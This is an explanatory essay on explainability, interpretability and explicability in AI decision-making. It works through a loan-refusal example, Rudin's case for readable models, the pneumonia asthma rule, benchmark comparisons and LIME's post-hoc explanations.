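# Explainability and interpretability in AI decisions, and how far they justify confidence

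## What "interpretable", "explainable" and "explicable" mean

Explainability and interpretability concern how far people can understand the way an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches its outputs. They matter most where an output feeds into a decision about a person, such as a loan, a diagnosis or a prison sentence. Interest in the subject goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, so a person could in principle follow the steps from facts to conclusion. Most current systems instead use machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to many past cases and then applies it to new ones. Some of these models are short enough to read, but others combine so many quantities that even their developers cannot follow the path from input to output. Companies also keep some models secret, so outsiders cannot read them. A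 model that people cannot follow, whether because of complexity or secrecy, is called a black box.

Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make such systems understandable, grew quickly after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency launched a programme under that name in 2016. The agency wanted end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). The hope was that users who understood a system would have the right kind of confidence in it. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as an explanation, which people in the field disagree about.

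### One refusal, four questions

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. She earns 28,000 a year, her debts equal 45% of her income, and she has been in her job for one year. The bank's model scores her application below the cut-off, and the bank refuses her. The question is why she was refused.

The applicant herself wants to know which facts counted against her, what she could change, and whether there is a mistake to contest. In the United States, Regulation B gives her part of this by requiring a creditor to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored (quoted in Broniatowski, 2021, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST).

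The loan officer, by contrast, must decide whether to follow the score in this case. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, distinguishes people who make decisions with an algorithm from people subject to those decisions, and the officer belongs to the first group. The officer may know that the applicant left a steady job for a better one, so her single year in the new job means less than it seems to. An explanation of what the score means for lending, and of when it is safe to set it aside, would help the officer decide.

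According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), developers seek explanations mainly for quality assurance, to test the system, find its faults and make it more robust. A developer who asks why the model refused this applicant wants to know whether it has learned a spurious pattern from its training data that will cause errors in thousands of other cases.

The regulator asks whether the bank is treating applicants lawfully. A model that isn't given applicants' ethnicity can still use their postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity where minorities live close together. Nobody can detect that from a single refusal letter. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the British academy of sciences, concludes that one decision may need several explanations for different audiences.

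### Definitions that conflict

Sokol and Flach (2021) observe in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that the field's basic concepts lack generally agreed definitions, which is perhaps unsurprising given how many purposes explanations serve. Broniatowski collects several definitions. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model's output in terms a human can understand, which makes "interpretable" and "explainable" near-synonyms. For Gilpin and colleagues, a good explanation is one after which people can no longer keep asking why. Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for readable models, distinguishes sharply between the two terms. She calls a model interpretable if it has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or true to the structure of its domain, and uses "explainable machine learning" to mean building a second model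 afterwards to explain a black box.

Rudin's distinction is close to common usage in machine learning, where "interpretable" means readable by design and "explainable" means explained afterwards. The online course XAI Tutorials also teaches it this way, and associates interpretability with "glass-box" models and explainability with black boxes.

The Royal Society draws the distinction differently. In its briefing, "interpretable" implies some sense of how the technology works, and "explainable" implies that a wider range of users can understand why or how the system reached a conclusion. The distinction depends on who understands and what they understand, not on when or by what method the explanation was made. The course prints these definitions directly above its own as though the two sets agreed. The Royal Society acknowledges in the briefing that usage is inconsistent, and has since archived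 its web page with a note that the content may not reflect its current position. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also ties explainability to the people whom an outcome affects.

Broniatowski nearly reverses the machine-learning usage. He draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store information in two forms at once, a detailed "verbatim" form and a "gist", which is the simple meaning the information has for them. People prefer to base decisions on the least precise gist that still makes a meaningful distinction. For Broniatowski, an explanation is a detailed description of the mechanism that produced an output. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the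 explanation is that the onboard computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

His longer example is an applicant rejected for a rented flat, and it carries over easily to the bank. The explanation of the rejection would state that the model is a logistic regression (a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability), list the weights, put in the applicant's figures and show that the probability of success falls below the threshold. This explanation need not identify the decisive fact, though a trained analyst might spot it. The interpretation, which the applicant could follow without knowing any machine learning, would be that she has no rental history, that landlords regard this as a risk, and that the remedy is to build one up.

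Suppose a bank gives a refused borrower a printout of the model's weights and a sentence saying that their debts are too high for their income. In common machine-learning usage, the printout makes the model interpretable, and the sentence is an explanation if a separate method produced it. Broniatowski would call the printout an explanation and the sentence something much closer to an interpretation. Under the Royal Society's definitions, the printout helps with interpretability but does little for explainability, because few borrowers could use it. A bank that promised its regulator an "interpretable" system could therefore meet one definition but not another.

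Even NIST has not settled on one usage. A second NIST report from the same year, by Phillips, Hahn and five colleagues including Broniatowski, uses "self-interpretable" for models that a human can read directly, which is the machine-learning sense. Outside technical circles, the distinctions mostly disappear. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a scoping review of 33 papers on emergency medicine, lists separate technical meanings for transparency, explainability, interpretability and explicability. The reviewers found that 29 of the papers discussed these ideas, but that the writers did not clearly distinguish them.

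### Explicability

"Explicability" is the term ethicists use. *AI4People* (2018), by Luciano Floridi and his colleagues, compared several sets of principles for AI and found the same demand under different names, including "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". It combined these under the term "explicability", which covers both intelligibility (how the system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

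Neither "interpretable" nor "explainable" includes the second part of explicability, accountability. If the bank's model is perfectly readable but no one at the bank will answer for the choice of cut-off or correct an error in the file, the decision is intelligible but still falls short of explicability. It also falls short if a named director takes full responsibility for a model that nobody can follow.

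Explicability is also one of the ethical principles in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines list being lawful, ethical and robust as separate requirements, so explicability is an ethical requirement, not a legal one. Philosophers disagree about how binding it is and what it is for. Cheon treats it as a duty that other duties can outweigh, and describes an ongoing dispute over whether it serves people's trust in the system or their autonomy.

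### The terms applied to the loan

The rest of this report uses these words as they are used in machine learning, except that "explainable" is broader. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. A system is explainable if someone can give an understandable account of its outputs by any means, so a bank with an interpretable model also has an explainable system. "Explicability" keeps the meaning that Floridi and his colleagues gave it. These definitions are useful because what people can check depends heavily on whether they can read the model itself or have only a separate account of it, and much of the argument over AI decisions is about that difference. The line is not perfectly sharp, since nobody can follow a long enough list of simple rules. The report also keeps Broniatowski's distinction, as the question of whether an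 explanation means anything to the person who receives it.

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard. It takes the applicant's income in thousands, adds four points for each year in the job, and subtracts one point for each percentage point of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. The bank lends if the total is zero or more. Her total is 28 + 4 − 45 = −13.

This rule is a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. The sum for her file is a local explanation, which describes one decision. With a readable model, anyone can work out the local explanation by putting three figures into the rule. The Royal Society suggests that local explanations often serve users best, for instance when they contest a loan refusal, and that developers may need global ones to see where a system will do well or badly.

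If the bank replaces the scorecard with a black box that takes in several hundred inputs and also refuses her, no one can read off the reason any more. The bank can still use a separate method, after the model has been trained, to account for its output. This account is called a post-hoc explanation. One widely used method, LIME, submits many slightly altered versions of her file to the black box, records the outputs, and fits a simple, readable model to the black box's behaviour on files similar to hers. The bank then takes its reasons from this simple model.

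Post-hoc explanations come in several forms, and two are easy to try on the scorecard, where the true rule is known. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The applicant would have passed with debts at 32% of income. She would also have passed with an income of 41,000 and debts still at 45% of it, or with four and a quarter years in the job. All of these are true, but a letter that includes only one of them shows her only one remedy.

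A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, usually by comparison with a reference case. Suppose the reference is an applicant with an income of 30,000, debts at 30% and three years in the job, who would score 12. Our applicant scores 25 points lower, with 15 of those points due to debts, 8 to time in the job and 2 to income. If the reference applicant has six years in the job instead, time in the job accounts for 20 points and replaces debts as the "principal reason" for the refusal, although the rule and our applicant have not changed.

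Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. If a post-hoc method attributes a black-box model's refusal of a bank applicant to her debts, the explanation is faithful if the refusal depended on those debts. But the model may have given most of its weight to her postcode, in a city where people with heavy debts cluster in certain districts. The explanation would then be plausible and understandable but wrong, and she could pay off her debts, apply again and be refused again. A simple check is to lower the debt figure in her file, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again.

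### Four principles, and a tension between two of them

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), the second NIST report, turns these ideas into requirements. The explanation principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so a letter that reads "score below threshold" would satisfy it. The meaningful principle requires that the intended recipients be able to understand the explanation. The explanation accuracy principle, which is roughly what faithfulness means here, requires the explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The knowledge limits principle requires a system to operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. The report gives the example of a bird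 classifier, which should not name a species when shown an apple or a badly blurred bird. Likewise, a lending model trained only on data from salaried employees should not score a fisherman with seasonal earnings.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which are easy to confuse. The bank may be right that the applicant would default but give her a false account of how its model reached that prediction, or it may accurately explain a bad decision. Researchers have long had standard measures of whether decisions are correct, but measures of whether explanations are correct were still being developed when Phillips and colleagues published their report. They also knew of only limited work on testing whether systems can detect when a case is beyond their limits.

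Making an explanation meaningful can conflict with making it accurate. The weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, so by some measures it is not very accurate, but its brevity is appropriate because a wide public can understand it at once and act. An engineer debugging a system instead needs a long account of its internal steps in technical language.

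The refused applicant is somewhere between the two. She can use the explanation "Your debts are too high for your income", but it omits that more time in her job would also have got her approved. A complete explanation, with several hundred weights and the way they combine, would be useless to her. Weller, a researcher whom Phillips and colleagues quote, compares a faithful explanation to the courtroom oath to tell "the whole truth". It is hard to see how one document could meet that standard and be short enough for her to read. Mathematicians have stated a version of this conflict between brevity and faithfulness as a theorem. The report by Phillips and colleagues lets the measure of accuracy vary with audience and purpose. That is sensible, but someone, in practice probably the bank, must still decide how much can safely be left out of her explanation.

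People do not obviously explain their decisions better than AI systems do. Phillips and colleagues held people to the same four principles and concluded from the psychological literature that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. Having to put reasons into words can even interfere with the judgment itself. One body of research found that most types of explanation forensic scientists use when presenting evidence to juries are misleading or prone to confuse. A loan officer who refused the same applicant without using a model might give her a fluent reason that had little to do with the refusal.

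Views differ on what people should have before they rely on a decision like this one. One view is that the bank should use a model that people can read, at least where the stakes are high. A second is that a black box is acceptable if a post-hoc explanation gives people a usable account of its outputs. A third is that evidence that the system performs well when tested justifies reliance, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. A fourth is that the bank owes the applicant reasons she can understand and challenge, however accurate its model is.

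## The case for models that people can read

The best-known defence of readable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop attaching explanations to black boxes and instead use models that people can follow. One of her arguments starts from her definition of an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the simple model agreed with the black box on every possible case, a lender could use it and drop the black box. If the two disagree on some cases, the explanation is wrong about those cases.

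If the simple model agrees with the bank's black box on 90% of refusals, it would approve 100 of every 1,000 applicants the black box refuses, so it cannot give the real reasons for those 100 refusals. The bank can at least find these cases by running both models. It is harder to find cases where both models refuse an applicant for different reasons.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely imitate one that uses only age and record. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS does not use race directly.

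This argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with debts at 32% of your income you would have passed", can be exactly true of a black box while revealing very little of how it works. Rudin's separate objection to such statements is that the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

Her other arguments are practical. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects many do not know this. Because the formula is hidden, they also cannot tell how much to allow. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, well over half of all forms will contain at least one mistake. The company that sells the score loses nothing when a mistake lengthens someone's sentence, and prisoners cannot check how their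 scores were calculated without seeing the formula.

She therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. For the same decisions, a weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which restates her position, points out that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single mistake does little harm.

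### Trees, scorecards and curves

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. A scorecard adds and subtracts points. Suppose the bank replaces its earlier formula with a scorecard. Its loan applicant earns 28,000, has debts equal to 45% of her income and has been in her job for one year. The bank scores her as follows.

| Item | Points | This applicant |
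|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts with | 50 | 50 |
| Income above 25,000 | +10 | +10 |
| Debts above 40% of income | −20 | −20 |
| Under two years in the job | −5 | −5 |
| Total | | 35 |

The pass mark is 50, so the bank refuses her. If her debts were below 40% of her income, she would score 55 and pass. Another year in the job would raise her score only to 40.

The three conditions allow only eight combinations, so anyone can list every possible total. The list shows that nobody with debts above 40% of income can pass, because the highest total they can reach is 40. This is not obvious from the points, which seem to balance three facts against each other. A regulator could work it out by hand, without any data on past applicants.

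A small decision tree also fits the same decisions. Applicants with debts above 40% are refused. Of the rest, those with an income above 25,000 are accepted, and the others are accepted only if they have been in their job for two years.

A readable model also helps the loan officer. If the applicant left a steady job for a better one, the officer can ignore the five-point deduction and see that the total would be 40, which is still a refusal. With a black box, the officer would not know whether the single year in the job had counted, or by how much.

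People wrote scorecards and rule lists by hand for decades, but an algorithm can now find them in data. CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a model with three rules. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors, and no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the model's rates of correct and false predictions on these data were similar to those of COMPAS. Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of candidate lists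 is enormous. CORELS relies on mathematical results that let it discard most of them without examining them.

Scorecards are crude at the edges. An applicant with debts at 41% of income loses 20 points and one with debts at 39% loses none. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces these steps with a curve for each input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a borrower defaults; β₀ is a baseline; and each f is a curve that turns one input into a number of points. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which points can be added. In medical models that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds. On it, a total of 0 means a probability of 50%, a total of −2.2 means about 10%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. To make a prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at the patient's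 or borrower's value, adds the heights to the baseline and converts the sum back to a probability. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

A plain GAM cannot represent facts that matter only in combination. Debts at 45% of income may be manageable for someone who earns 200,000 and ruinous for someone who earns 28,000. The pairwise version, GA2M, adds terms of the form f(xᵢ, xⱼ), each of which a person can view as a heat map with one input on each axis. Training fits the ordinary GAM first, then looks for pairs of inputs that would reduce its remaining errors, and uses held-back data to decide how many pairs to keep. A leading modern GAM is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed by Microsoft Research, and most of the recent comparisons with black boxes use it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the EBM in detail.

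### The asthma rule

The most famous case for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) The researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

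The researchers were alarmed by a rule that a different, readable system had learned from the same kind of data: pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. The records therefore showed how patients fared after treatment, but the project needed to know how they would fare without it. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

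The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, but they rejected neural networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

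Twenty years later, Caruana and his colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. The asthma pattern appeared again, as one of 56 graphs. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had noticed neither pattern. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract on the work, adds heart disease to the list and says the researchers believe the old neural network had learned these patterns without anyone knowing. A doctor can repair the GA2M by deleting or redrawing a graph.

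Ordinary testing would probably not have caught the problem. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule would have made the model look more accurate. Whether the rule is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who want to know how patients fare under the care they actually get.

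The case is limited as evidence because the researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule and did not observe it there. A readable model also does not identify which of its patterns are wrong. Everyone who saw the asthma graph knew enough medicine to distrust it, but the same model's graph for age has small jumps in risk at 67 and 86, and the researchers could only guess at the causes. The first might reflect retirement and changes in insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data. The researchers warn against treating the curves as causes, since adding or removing an input would change the other curves.

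### Whether readability costs accuracy

The 1990s researchers gave up some accuracy for a model they could check. Rudin calls it a myth that this sacrifice is always necessary, though many people in the field assume it is. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, which in practice means tables whose columns each make sense alone, such as age, income or number of prior arrests. One of her examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. She reports no difference in performance between black boxes and interpretable models on the competition data, and her team won one of the prizes with an additive model.

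She also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of readability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. But because the team could read the results, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a given family whose error on a given dataset is within some small margin ε of the best one's. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the best model misclassifies 150 of a bank's 1,000 past loans and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that misclassifies 160 or fewer. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied,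 it probably includes some simple models, so the bank only has to find one.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the recorded facts can't explain. Two borrowers may have identical records, yet one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. No model can predict both outcomes correctly. The fine detail of a complex model partly reflects such accidents, so a simpler model can omit it with little loss of accuracy. The argument holds only if the simpler family of models can approximate the complex one reasonably well, and according to the paper, the effect may be weaker where there is little noise.

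This argument is about what is likely, and it is difficult to check directly. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing the whole set of good models is generally infeasible. In a large set, two equally accurate scorecards can also disagree about the same applicant, so whether she gets the loan may depend on which one the bank happened to choose. Rudin sees the abundance of good models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, though the applicant might disagree.

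Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin when the readable model is additive. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest mean AUC, 0.9188, just ahead of LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168), two standard black boxes that each combine many decision trees. Sixteen of the datasets were artificial, and the EBM's lead came from those. The published averages imply that the three methods tied on the 24 real datasets, each scoring about 0.908 or 0.909.

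*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reached much the same result for heart disease. On 88,413 survey respondents, an EBM scored 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430 and CatBoost, another tree-based black box, 0.8439. TabICL, a large neural network trained in advance to handle many kinds of tables, scored 0.8440. TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score everyone, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

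Shorter and simpler models do worse. In the comparison on 40 datasets, the two most compact methods trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.358 on a scale from 0 to 1, a single decision tree scored 0.932 and XGBoost scored 0.974. On another, they scored 0.224, 0.448 and 0.638 respectively. On a third, however, logistic regression came within 0.015 of XGBoost.

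*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, ranks methods with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The gap between two methods' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other on a given dataset. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the benchmark fixes a standard random forest, a black box made of many trees, at 1,000. In the 2025 results, the best linear model rated 919 and the leading method 1,569. A later leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), covering 51 datasets and 99 methods, rates a pretrained neural network called Kumo-Tabular at 1,957. Ratings from the two leaderboards are only roughly comparable because they include different methods. Elo counts wins, not margins, so a method can rate very highly by winning often but narrowly. Still, linear models were far behind the best black boxes in 2025, and newer black boxes appear to be even stronger.

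So far, Rudin's claim holds up well for additive models on ordinary tables and often fails for the shortest models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, no method was reliably ahead, and a dataset's measurable properties gave little help in choosing one. A bank that wants an accurate readable model therefore has to try several.

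Additive models also lose performance when the outcome depends mainly on many inputs acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes. A GA2M can represent interactions between pairs of inputs, but not a pattern that involves five inputs at once.

Images are an extreme case because a single pixel carries almost no information, and a dog is recognizable only from how thousands of pixels relate to each other. There is also little of the noise that makes Rashomon sets large, since people agree on whether most photographs show a dog. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains with images, and that the choice of algorithm matters for both images and speech.

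Her answer is to build some readability into the neural network. She and her colleagues designed one that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, so it labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Its accuracy was close to that of the ordinary network they built it from. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), claims that such designs lose no accuracy even on the hardest image benchmarks. But a person can follow only the last step of these networks. The viewer can see which patches the network matched but not how it decided they were alike, and most of the computation goes into that decision.

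The gap is even wider for language. No rule list or sum of curves can summarise a medical record or answer a free-form question as a large language model does, so a rule that prefers readable models of equal performance would have no readable model to choose. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* similarly objects that, in science generally, intrinsically readable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

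### How long a readable model can be

How much of a model a person can take in matters if the most accurate readable models are also the longest. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a study of rules for children with torso injuries, kept every model below ten logical steps so that doctors could work through it at the bedside. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia GA2M has 56 graphs, and their GA2M for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days has 4,456 terms. The readmission model's AUC was 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for the best black box they tried and 0.7523 for logistic regression.

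They call the larger model surprisingly intelligible, because a doctor doesn't need to read all of it to understand one prediction. The software sorts the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to hospital, the top terms reflected 40 past stays, 19 of them in the last year. Often, fewer than 100 terms were relevant to any one patient. But the researchers do not report testing whether doctors could follow the model. Nobody could check 4,456 graphs as carefully as the asthma graph was checked, so a harmful pattern could go unnoticed even though every part of the model is open to view.

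Billa and colleagues distinguish two properties that are both called "readable". A person can work through a small decision tree from start to finish in their head. With an EBM, a person can inspect each part and see how the parts add up, but could not hold the whole model in mind at once. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested how quickly people lose the ability to work through a model as it becomes more complex. Its 1,000 participants had to work out a model's output for a given input and say how the output would change if the input changed slightly. They made more mistakes when the model required more arithmetic and comparisons.

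Even a small decision tree can mislead someone who reads it correctly. Suppose an applicant has low debts, an income of 22,000 and three years in her job. Her path through the bank's tree includes all three facts, so she might conclude that her low income contributed to her acceptance. It didn't, because the tree accepts anyone with low debts and at least two years in the job, whatever their income. *No silver bullet* shows that reasons found by inspection can contain any number of such redundant facts, and argues that readable models therefore need computed explanations as well. The problem is smaller than it is for black boxes, though, because software can compute exact, minimal reasons for decision trees very efficiently, according to the same article.

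### What people do with a model they can see

Rudin expects readable models to help people make decisions, and experiments can test this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and those with a model saw the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. It used either two of the facts, bathrooms and floor area, or all eight, and the screen either showed or hid its weights. A fifth group in the first experiment had no model.

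In that experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats, learning the true price after each guess, and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The people who could see the two-fact model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, guessed its predictions most accurately. A short, visible model was easier to understand in at least that sense.

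Understanding the short model did not help people use it better. For ordinary flats, people who saw it followed its predictions no more closely than people given the long, hidden model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its figures. Having any model was better than having none, but accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the four presentations.

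The last two flats were chosen to mislead. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the large weight on bathrooms pushed the model's price far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003, meaning that a difference this large would arise about three times in a thousand if seeing the weights had no effect). On the other flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, both groups stayed about equally close to the model's price, but those who saw the weights made less accurate estimates. People without a model estimated that flat's price more accurately than either group.

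A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave almost the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all twelve flats before they saw the model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that a screen full of figures had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but had no significant effect on those who saw it.

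Defenders of readable models can point out that the "hidden" model was the same simple formula with its weights covered up, so the experiments measured the effect of displaying weights. They did not compare a scorecard with a real black box or with a black box plus an explanation. The participants were also members of the public pricing flats, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that doctors, judges or data scientists might behave differently, as might people using decision trees or rule lists. The researchers suggest that designers could hide the weights until a user asks for them, flag unusual cases, and have people record their own judgement first. The third and fourth experiments give the last two suggestions some support.

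The researchers' own method is perhaps the best reply, because they built the three-bathroom trap by reading the model. They saw the $350,000 weight and knew at once what kind of flat the model would misprice. Finding that out from a black box would have taken far more work. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule in the same way. Both groups had time and relevant knowledge and were looking for faults in the model, whereas the participants had a price to estimate. That supports reading a model before anyone relies on it. There is much less evidence for Rudin's other hope, that a judge or loan officer who can see the formula will know when to depart from it. On ordinary flats people lost accuracy by departing from the model, and on the strangest flat those who saw the formula departed from it too little.

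## The case for explaining complex models after the fact

Nobody can read the inner workings of the most accurate models for images and free text. Defenders of post-hoc explanation argue that an account of a model's outputs can still give users what they need. We already accept such accounts from each other. A loan officer explains a refusal by talking about the applicant's debts, and nobody expects her to describe the activity in her brain.

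Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give this argument a philosophical basis. They explain a decision by the outside facts it depended on, whereas machine learning researchers usually take an explanation to be an account of the model's internal state. They adapt an idea from the philosophy of knowledge, that a fact explains someone's belief if the person would not hold the belief had the fact been different. By the same test, an applicant's debts explain why a model rejected her if it would have approved her with lower debts, however many weights the model has.

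They also argue that an explanation need only serve the purpose someone wants it for, and that an applicant can understand a refusal, contest it or do better next time without knowing the model's internal logic. The US defence agency's explainable AI programme had similarly practical aims.

Phillips and colleagues found people's accounts of their own judgments largely unreliable, so an explanation only as good as a person's would be a poor basis for contesting a loan refusal. But a model has one advantage over a loan officer, because anyone with access can run it again on an altered application and see whether the explanation holds.

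### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME avoids Rudin's objection to simple copies of black boxes, because the model it fits around each case only has to be accurate for similar cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method and designed it to work with any model, so that developers could compare rival models with a single tool. It has five steps:

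1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts removed.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

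In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a loan, the result might be that each extra percentage point of debt lowers the applicant's score by 0.02, and each extra thousand of income raises it by 0.01.

LIME's answer can depend on how quickly the weights shrink with distance. Suppose a black box lowers an applicant's score sharply if her debts exceed 40% of her income, but otherwise ignores debts. Our applicant's debts are at 45%. If only files between 43% and 47% count, every altered file gets the same score, and LIME gives debts no importance. If files at 35% count too, it gives them a great deal. Wachter and colleagues found that simple local models could give widely varying estimates of importance even for a model with one input.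 *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in how LIME builds its explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that perhaps no straight line can be faithful to a model that bends sharply close to the case. They add that LIME can measure how well its formula fits the altered files and show the user the result.

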